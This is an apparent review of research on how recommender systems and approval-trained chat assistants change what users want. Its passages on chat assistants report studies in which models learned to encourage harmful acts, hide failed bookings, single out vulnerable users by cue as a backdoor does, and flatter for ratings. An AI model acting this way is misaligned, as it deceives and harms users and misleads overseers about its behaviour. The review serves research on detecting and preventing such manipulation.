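Attitude surveys measure political opinions. To test whether a feed changes people's tastes, researchers have to separate those tastes from what the recommender shows them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter selected with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in a mixed order and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

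The engagement-based ranking showed people more emotional tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, and people said that such tweets made them feel worse about that side. People did not prefer the political tweets that this ranking selected. When Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more content that agreed with their existing views.

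This experiment measured what a ranking selects and how people react as they read. It did not assign people to a feed and measure their attitudes weeks later, so it doesn't show whether the reactions last. It shows that a system can get many clicks without giving people what they say they want, so a rise in engagement isn't evidence that users are more satisfied or that their tastes have moved towards the feed.

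In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of viewers' choices from that of the recommender. Some bots replayed a real user's viewing history, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage. The difference between the two groups gives an estimate of what the user's own choices added to the recommendations.

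"Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots" concludes that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. When a bot with a partisan viewing history switched to moderate videos, its sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, while its homepage recommendations adjusted more slowly.

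Because a bot has no tastes to change, this method measures how recommendations respond to viewing but not how viewers respond to recommendations. It also treats a person's viewing history as their own choice, even though YouTube was recommending videos to them at the time. If recommendations had given someone a taste for partisan videos in 2020, this method would count their partisan viewing in 2021 as their own preference. The results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube steadily pushes people towards extremes whatever they choose, but they don't show how people came to want what they watch.

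In a 2025 study, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues tried to measure how real viewers respond to recommendations, using experiments modelled on YouTube. Brief exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had little effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues group this work with other studies on simulated platforms and warn that the results may not carry over to how people use real ones.

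Clicks can also change because users are trying to influence the system. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some users like posts by creators they believe the platform suppresses. A researcher who sees these clicks in a log might mistake them for a change in taste. This is another problem for the choice model from section 1, which assumes that people pick the items they value.

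### Effects over weeks and effects over years

Most of these experiments lasted between ten days and three months, but many people have used algorithmic feeds for more than a decade. An effect too small to detect in a few weeks could matter if it accumulates.

A null result at seven weeks is compatible with either a very large or a very small effect over ten years. Suppose a feed makes someone 0.01 standard deviations more partisan every seven weeks, which none of these experiments could have detected. If the effects added up, the total after ten years would be about 0.74 standard deviations, a very large change. If half of the accumulated effect wore off every seven weeks, the total would never go above 0.02.

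The same uncertainty applies to positive results. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers who ran the X experiment, told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the effects on opinions were small by the usual conventions but emerged in only seven weeks, whereas people have been using such feeds for years. But most of the change may already have happened in those seven weeks. In a summary for the University of St.Gallen, the team suggests that opinions about current issues shift fairly quickly, while political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

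Stray and colleagues argue that their six-month experiment was long enough to measure the long-run effect, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform's algorithm. They take this figure from the paper by Mladenov and colleagues that introduced the chocolate and kale model. The figure describes how quickly users respond to platform changes, so it may not apply to political attitudes, which could take longer to settle.

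A longer experiment would still miss effects that spread between people. Iyer notes that people whose feed became chronological in the Meta experiment still saw what friends with the algorithmic feed posted, which may have reflected what the algorithm had shown those friends. If a platform changed everyone's feed at once, creators and politicians might also change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make their rankings work better at full scale, but an experiment that gives different feeds to people on the same platform can't test this.

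### Whether the system gains from the change

The X experiment provides the best evidence that a feed trained for engagement changes attitudes, but a system could cause that shift without planning. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response to each tweet, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. If a system's horizon is the longest one in any of its metrics, Twitter's was short. Conservative activists may have appeared more often because their posts got more responses, in which case the change in readers' opinions was a side effect.

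Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests to choose ranking algorithms that keep users coming back. This testing is an outer loop of the kind described in section 3, so it could give a platform a longer horizon and favour algorithms that make users easier to retain by changing what they want. But the tests can only select for changes that affect their results, and most changes in people's attitudes may be too slow or too small to do so.

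To test whether a platform gains from changing its users, researchers could randomly assign some users to a long-horizon recommender for a year and others to a feed that doesn't optimise engagement, then give everyone the same feed and compare how much they use it. If the recommender group used the common feed more, the platform would have gained from the change in them. The researchers would also have to count people who had left, since departures alone can raise average use among those who remain.

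Even that result would not show that the system had learned to cause the change. The researchers would also need to test a myopic recommender with the same data and content. If both changed users by the same amount, the change would be a side effect of showing people what they click on. It would be evidence of a learned strategy if the long-horizon recommender caused larger changes in the directions that later brought more engagement, and gave up some early clicks to do so. The simulated recommender in section 4 did this when it showed left-wing users right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on.

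None of the platform experiments used such a design. Several measured engagement and attitudes in the same people, but an increase in both could mean that the feed affected each separately. The Google work on advertising comes closest, because it treats users' learned responses as affecting later income, but those users learned to ignore ads.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of "undesirable and manipulative preference influence" in practice had yet to be measured. Researchers have since measured some of it. Gauthier and colleagues measured how far one commercial feed moved its users' opinions, and the reranking experiments measured how far researchers can change attitudes with rankings of their own. Milli and colleagues showed that people often don't want the political content an engagement-based ranking selects, which is relevant to whether the influence is undesirable.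 These experiments don't show how much engagement a real recommender gains by changing its users, or whether long-horizon training makes such changes larger. Companies that run these systems have the logs and the control over feeds needed to find out, while independent researchers have mostly had to work with browser extensions, surveys and paid volunteers.

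## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Independent researchers can't retrain a commercial feed, but they can download a language model, train it to please its users and see what it learns. Companies train language models further to turn them into chat assistants, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies the annotators prefer, and the assistant is trained to write replies that this second model scores highly.

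The assistant generally has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can only learn what works on annotators as a group. But if companies train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chat apps, the person who reads the reply also supplies the reward, as a recommender's users do when they click. The assistant can earn approval by being useful, or by hiding its mistakes and telling people what they want to hear. It also has more ways to influence people than a recommender does, because it writes its own material and can use whatever they reveal about themselves.

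### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. All the users were simulated. Training ran in rounds:

1. The model replied to simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations.
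2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. With 160 conversations per environment, that made ten of each.
4. KTO, an algorithm that can learn from single ratings instead of paired comparisons, made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

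The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. There were four kinds of environment:

| Environment | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the harm |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
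| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medication from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to closely watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Training also made Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

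Action advice is the closest to the recommender case. The model's first reply affects whether the user tries the harmful action, and a user who tries it has a good experience and gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The reward therefore depends on a change in the user, as in the diagrams from section 4, but the model can get it within two exchanges.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and the harmful actions always turn out well at first. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from plausible feedback, and their results can't be used to estimate how often it would emerge in a real product.

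### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling would not approve of a reply that encouraged them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who approve of harmful replies, and others who prefer good advice. Each user had a short profile like one an assistant might keep in memory. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

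Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

A hypothetical example shows how training on ratings can reward harmful replies even when few users are gameable. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a good one 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If a model gives everyone the same kind of reply, harmful replies raise its average rating only when more than about 55% of users are gameable. If it can distinguish the two groups, it can give harmful replies only to gameable users, gaining 5 points from each without lowering anyone else's rating. With 2% gameable users, its average rating rises from 7.92 to 8.02, which a company would probably take for a slight improvement.

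The word "gullible" might have given the model an unfair hint, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable. When the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and learned it faster than before. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them using the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

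Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present. Personalisation also treats people differently according to cues, and it has benefits. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging everyone's preferences serves nobody well, and that developers can manage the risk of manipulation by setting limits that apply to every user. Such limits only help if someone can detect when the model has crossed them.

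### Safety training and a judging model

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to every round of training, using two public collections of human judgements about replies. Even when this made up to 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means flattering people and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. But these tests already detected the problem poorly. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Standard tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so a company would have to check the model on conversations like those used in training.

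The other remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but the judge still missed much of this. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from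 the borderline ones that remained.

The models' written reasoning was of limited use as a warning of harmful replies. When Williams and colleagues had a model reason before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though training had never included written reasoning. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

### Real users' approval

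In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant Meta AI on the hearts that users can attach to its messages. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested two versions, one with a low weight on hearts and one with triple that weight, against a version trained without hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

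The low weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%, while the high weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The assistant also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. In the version with the high weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Saying goodbye to get hearts works only over a short horizon, because it can end a conversation that would otherwise have continued.

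This experiment shows that training on real approval changes an assistant's behaviour and users reward the change. Han and colleagues don't report whether the assistant treated vulnerable people differently. Targeting would be harder to learn from their data than in the simulation, where the model got a rating for every reply. If 2% of users were gameable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, a million messages would include only about 20 hearts from them. But a billion messages would include 20,000, and large assistants handle a lot of traffic.

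OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over a related problem. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

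Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. This is an outer loop of the kind described in section 3, because approval was both a training reward and a reason to keep the resulting model. The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal alone, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report whether the few days of flattery changed what any user believed or wanted.

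In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. The most common kind was the risk of false beliefs, and severe cases of it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

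In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often regretted. It stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings would therefore be rewarding it for harm that users don't notice.

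The ratings don't show that the assistant won approval by misleading anyone. Someone who already believes in a conspiracy may simply like a reply that agrees with them, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts written to elicit such behaviour, choosing the replies this model scored highest did not change the rate of bad replies much.

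### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Assistants may be sycophantic for reasons unrelated to ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

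In contrast, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning made sycophancy worse. A formal result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) may explain why findings differ. Optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring replies. For example, if 30% of a model's replies are sycophantic, training will increase sycophancy if 50% of its highest-scoring replies are sycophantic and reduce it if only 20% are.

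How much people's ratings favour agreement varies a great deal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a slight preference for the more agreeable of two replies across three collections of human judgements, often when agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. This gap of 8.6 points widened to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In a collection that sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the gap was slightly negative.

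These results are compatible with what Williams and colleagues found. Their model already agreed with users about politics before training, and training on ratings made this agreement more extreme, whereas its encouragement of theft mostly emerged during training. They also retrained the model repeatedly on ratings of its latest replies, including ratings from users it could learn to recognise.

Memory can increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the simulated user directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by almost 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different simulated person also raised inappropriate agreement, so the models were not only adapting to the individual. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

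### Gaming a rating and changing a person

The simulated recommender in section 4 changed what its users clicked on and then benefited from the change. Williams and colleagues call what their models learned "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in someone's preferences or values. The gameable users in therapy talk wanted encouragement from the start, and the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them.

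This still goes beyond the recommender evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system could only choose among three kinds of article and count clicks, while a language model wrote its own persuasive text and aimed it at particular people. The field experiments on feeds measured average effects across thousands of users, which would make an effect confined to 2% of them hard to detect.

No one has tested in practice whether a language model would learn to change people over a longer period. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

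Sharma and colleagues found around 50 cases in which real users seemed to adopt distorted beliefs that the assistant had validated. Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. But the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell what these people believed a month earlier or later, or whether they would have reached the same beliefs without the assistant.

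Companies have a commercial reason to train over longer periods. At Meta, new users had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week if their share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, but it was one reason Meta chose hearts as the reward. Han and colleagues suggest using retention itself as a future training signal, but warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

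## Penalising the preference shifts a recommender causes

Training a recommender on retention, or on any other long-term signal, gives it a stronger incentive to change its users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that every recommender will change people to some extent. They propose that designers estimate the changes a new recommender would cause before releasing it, compare them with changes the designers trust, and penalise the recommender for the difference during training. The method needs only an assumption about how people choose and the records platforms already keep of what each user saw and picked.

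### Learning a user model from logs

The assumption is the choice model from section 1. Call the set of items on offer at one step a slate. Then

P(user picks x) ∝ s(x) · e^(β x·u)

where s(x) is the share of the slate that item x takes up, x·u is the item's value to the user, and β is the user's reliability.

We can use this formula to infer a user's preferences from their picks. Suppose β is 1 and a user either values politics 2 units more than cooking or values the two equally, and we think these are equally likely. From a slate split evenly between the two topics, the politics fan picks politics 88% of the time and the indifferent user 50%, so one politics pick raises the probability that the user is a fan from 50% to 64%. If nine items in ten were about politics, even the indifferent user would pick politics 90% of the time, and the same pick would raise the probability only to 52%.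 We couldn't distinguish these two cases from a log that recorded clicks but not slates.

Since preferences also change, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on whole sequences. It takes a user's slates and picks so far and outputs a probability for each preference they might have at the next step. The choice model combines these probabilities with the next slate to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the item the user actually picked. To predict later picks well, the network has to learn from the data how preferences change, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans had to write down a rule for how opinions change.

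Different beliefs can predict the same picks, so the data may not show which belief is right. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but say it caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the mathematical form the beliefs could take.

### Simulating a recommender before release

To estimate what a new recommender would do to a user, the method extends that user's log with imagined steps:

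1. The network reads the log and outputs a belief about the user's preferences.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate.
3. The simulation draws a pick at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to the log and starts again.

Running this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of the user's preferences at any later step. The forecast becomes less reliable as the new recommender's slates differ more from those in the logs. If the new recommender shows people long runs of one topic and no earlier system did, the network must extrapolate how people respond. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough because they come from many different systems.

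Another weakness of the logs is that their users have already spent time with the old recommender. If it drew someone towards extreme content last year, a forecast that starts today treats their extreme taste as normal. So Carroll and colleagues train a further network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later picks. A third network then uses those preferences to estimate what the same person would have come to like had they used a different recommender from the start. The penalty depends on this estimate, which was somewhat less accurate than the others in their tests, partly because the method recovers only the user's initial preferences and not the rest of their state of mind.

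### Two safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a harmful change. They list some changes that designers can reasonably trust, called safe shifts, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to look more closely. (Research on the side effects of AI systems calls this kind of reference a baseline.) The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is what they prefer by then, and vₜ is what they would have preferred at that step after a safe shift. The distance is large when people like what they pick but would not have liked it otherwise.

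In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose a user's taste moves from 130° to 270° and they pick an item at 270°. Its value is 1 to them now and −0.77 to their original self, so the distance for that step is 1.77. If they picked an item at 200°, halfway between the two tastes, both selves would value it at 0.34 and the distance would be zero. The distance therefore measures how differently the two selves value the user's picks, not how far the user's taste has moved.

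One way to define a safe shift is as no shift, with vₜ equal to the user's initial preferences at every step. This penalises all change, including change the platform didn't cause. If someone starts listening to jazz after going to a concert with a friend, a recommender judged only by this distance would score better by continuing to recommend what they listened to before. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

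The paper's other safe shifts are natural preference shifts, the changes a user would go through if the recommender chose items at random. The ideal baseline would be how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and take in everything on the platform and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so the paper uses a random feed instead, which at least removes the recommender's power to decide what people see.

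A random feed is an odd picture of nature, though. It shows whatever creators happen to upload, so if 40% of new videos were celebrity gossip, the "natural" user would get a diet of 40% gossip. Creators also make more of what earlier recommenders promoted, so the old system still influences the mix. And most people would close an app that showed them random videos. The simulated users can't do this, because they have to pick something from every slate. (Carroll and colleagues note that adding a "nothing" option to each slate would fix it.)

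They respond to these problems by using both references at once, as a hedge. They also concede that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

### The penalised objective

The full objective subtracts both distances from long-term engagement, with weights ν₁ for initial preferences and ν₂ for natural shifts. Each distance already contains the engagement term xₜ·uₜ, so collecting terms and rescaling gives

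maximise Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + w₁ xₜ·u₀ + w₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ]

Here u₀ is the user's initial preferences and uₜʳⁿᵈ is their preferences after t steps with the random recommender. In this form, the objective combines ratings of each pick under the user's current preferences, u₀ and uₜʳⁿᵈ. The experiments weight the three ratings equally, with ν₁ and ν₂ each set to one third. The sum of ν₁ and ν₂ must be less than 1 for the objective to reward present engagement.

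Bob's conversion in section 2 shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose a random feed would have left Bob as he was, so both safe versions of him are the original Bob. Once he has changed, each conspiracy item earns 100 from converted Bob and −100(w₁ + w₂) from the two safe versions. Doing nothing earns 10 from each version, with the same weights. Converting him is therefore not worthwhile over any horizon once w₁ + w₂ exceeds about 0.82. The equal weights in the experiments add up to 2, well above this.

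(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would pay the recommender for causing shifts. This is presumably a misprint, since the stated objective and the results both fit a subtraction.)

### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate against them. The simulated users follow a model from economics in which people adjust their tastes to what they expect to be available. After each slate, a user expects future slates to resemble the most common items in this one, and tends to move towards preferences that such a feed would satisfy.

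All users start with tastes near 130°. β depends on where a user's taste lies, with local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users near 270° choose much more reliably. Under the choice model, a user at 270° who faces an even spread of items picks items worth 0.86 on average, while a user at 80° picks items worth 0.45. Both points attract users. A recommender does better with users at 270°, but that point is much further from where they start. With the random recommender, users drifted mostly towards 80°.

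The researchers trained recommenders with and without the penalty, each in a myopic version (γ = 0) and a long-horizon version (γ = 0.99). They first trained them on the simulated users themselves, so that errors in the learned user model could not affect the results. The table gives average cumulative scores for the same recommendations, rated by different preferences in each row.

| Picks rated by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
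|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% and gathered users in one region of the circle, far from where they had started. These users liked what they picked, but their original selves would have been indifferent to it on average, and their "natural" selves would have disliked it. With the penalty, the summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05 and users' tastes stayed closer to both their original and their "natural" tastes.

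The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised result is also below what the myopic recommender got with no penalty. On a platform where long-horizon training adds as little as it did at YouTube, a penalty would presumably also reduce engagement only a little, but the simulation doesn't test such a platform.

The penalised long-horizon recommender also has a negative distance from initial preferences (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), meaning that users would have enjoyed its picks more with their initial preferences than they did with their actual ones. It seems to have kept serving users' old tastes after those tastes had begun to change, which is a mild form of the problem the researchers warned about.

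### Results with a learned user model

A real company has no access to the true users, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a user model learned from logs. They trained the model on 7,500 of the 10,000 simulated trajectories in the logs, each ten steps long. They then trained some of the long-horizon recommenders against this model and scored every recommender with both the true users and the model's estimates.

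| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the user model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the user model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender had trained only on imagined users. The estimates put both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates keep the ordering of the recommenders, which is true between the penalised and unpenalised groups, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders.

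The user model, however, overrated both of the recommenders that shifted people most, one of them by more than double. It estimated that the natural selves of users with the first unpenalised system would have rated their picks at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model probably overrated these recommenders because they lead users into situations that the logs seldom cover. The overestimates for the two recommenders, of 2.6 and 3.8 points, are about as large as the true gap of 3.4 between the myopic and long-horizon recommenders without a penalty. The learned model can identify an extreme case, but the published results don't show whether it could tell a moderately manipulative recommender from a harmless one.

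The logs also suited the method, because in half of the trajectories the recommender showed an even spread of items 80% of the time, much as the random recommender does. A commercial platform has far fewer records of people using a nearly random feed.

### How much the test can show

The penalised recommender trained on the summed score, so its lead on that score is unsurprising. The result shows that training can find a policy that all three versions of a user rate highly. The simulated users have no welfare apart from these ratings, so the result isn't evidence that the sum tracks anything the user would care about. Training with one safe shift and scoring with the other would have been a fairer test.

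The rankings would also hold under some unequal weights. If each safe rating counted only a fifth as much as engagement, the penalised long-horizon recommender would still beat the unpenalised one. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender would rank below the myopic one as long as each safe rating counted at least about 0.35 as much as engagement. Someone who gave the safe ratings less weight than that would conclude that long-horizon training was an improvement even without the penalty.

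The attractors are a more serious limitation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people, and that real settings may not have this property. The simulation tests whether the penalty suppresses manipulation when manipulation is highly rewarded. It doesn't measure how often manipulation is rewarded in practice, and the field experiments in section 5 found small effects on attitudes over weeks or months.

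The method also depends on the choice model. The researchers tested the network with a wrong choice model, but they changed only β in parts of the circle and kept the formula, so the simulated users still picked items according to their value. The people in section 5 who click to influence the system would not follow that formula. Carroll and colleagues reply that earlier simulations had to assume everything about how users change, whereas their method assumes only how users choose. A company could avoid even that assumption by predicting behaviour and measuring distances between behaviours, but it could then no longer distinguish what people want from what the feed shows them.

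### Changes that people would welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but say that "the execution is lacking". They object that neither reference takes account of what the user thinks of the change. Someone who wants to get into chess might be delighted if an app led them through lessons until they loved it. Their initial preferences wouldn't include chess, and a random feed would never have taught it to them, so the penalty would treat this change much like Bob's conversion.

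Ashton and Franklin argue that only a person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, can separate the two cases. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. People also commonly wish they liked something they don't, as one of the two writers does with mushrooms. People have preferences about how their tastes change too, and most accept a change they set out to make more readily than one somebody else arranged. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users about an item's likely effect before showing it, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also tell users what it believes they like and let them correct it.

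They admit one weakness in the proposal, which is that a system that had to respect meta-preferences could try to change those instead. They think this would be harder, because people's wishes about themselves are more stable than their momentary tastes, but they leave open how much harder. They also give no algorithm. Carroll and colleagues could compute their penalty from clicks, but nobody can tell from clicks alone whether something is a guilty pleasure.

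### Penalties and real users

There seems to be no published test of the penalty on a live platform, and the nearest work changes at least one part of it. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes researchers at Meta, penalises harm directly instead of distance from a reference. It models how recommendations change people's interests, including their tendency to consume harmful content, and looks for the policy that best balances clicks against harm once those interests have settled. On simulated users initialised with real movie data, its policies beat the alternatives on both clicks and harm. This method doesn't need an estimate of how preferences would change naturally, but somebody has to decide in advance which items are harmful, so it wouldn't catch a shift towards content that nobody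 had labelled harmful.

In the experiment described in section 5, Stray and colleagues instead tested rankings on real users. Some of these rankings came from a competition in which expert judges looked for designs with a theoretical reason to benefit people. This method avoids both the choice model and the simulated user, but it takes months and can compare only a handful of rankings.

A campaign in China shows why forecasts made before release may fail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on a short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by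 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people little celebrity content, so it had little evidence of whether they liked it. When they responded to the reminders, it began recommending more of it, and they stayed longer. The size of the effect is surprising, since only about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the figures are averages over everyone in the treatment group, the effect on those who got a reminder must have been several times larger.

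On this reading, the campaign uncovered a taste that people already had. A penalty on induced shifts should ignore such a case, but it would do so only if the user model already included that taste. The logs from before the campaign would have given little evidence of it, because these users had rarely had a chance to pick celebrity videos. The weeks of extra celebrity content that followed might also have strengthened the taste, and usage figures alone can't separate the two effects. Carroll and colleagues also simulate a recommender that responds to each user's history but whose policy stays fixed after release, whereas the Chinese platform's system kept updating itself from users' responses.

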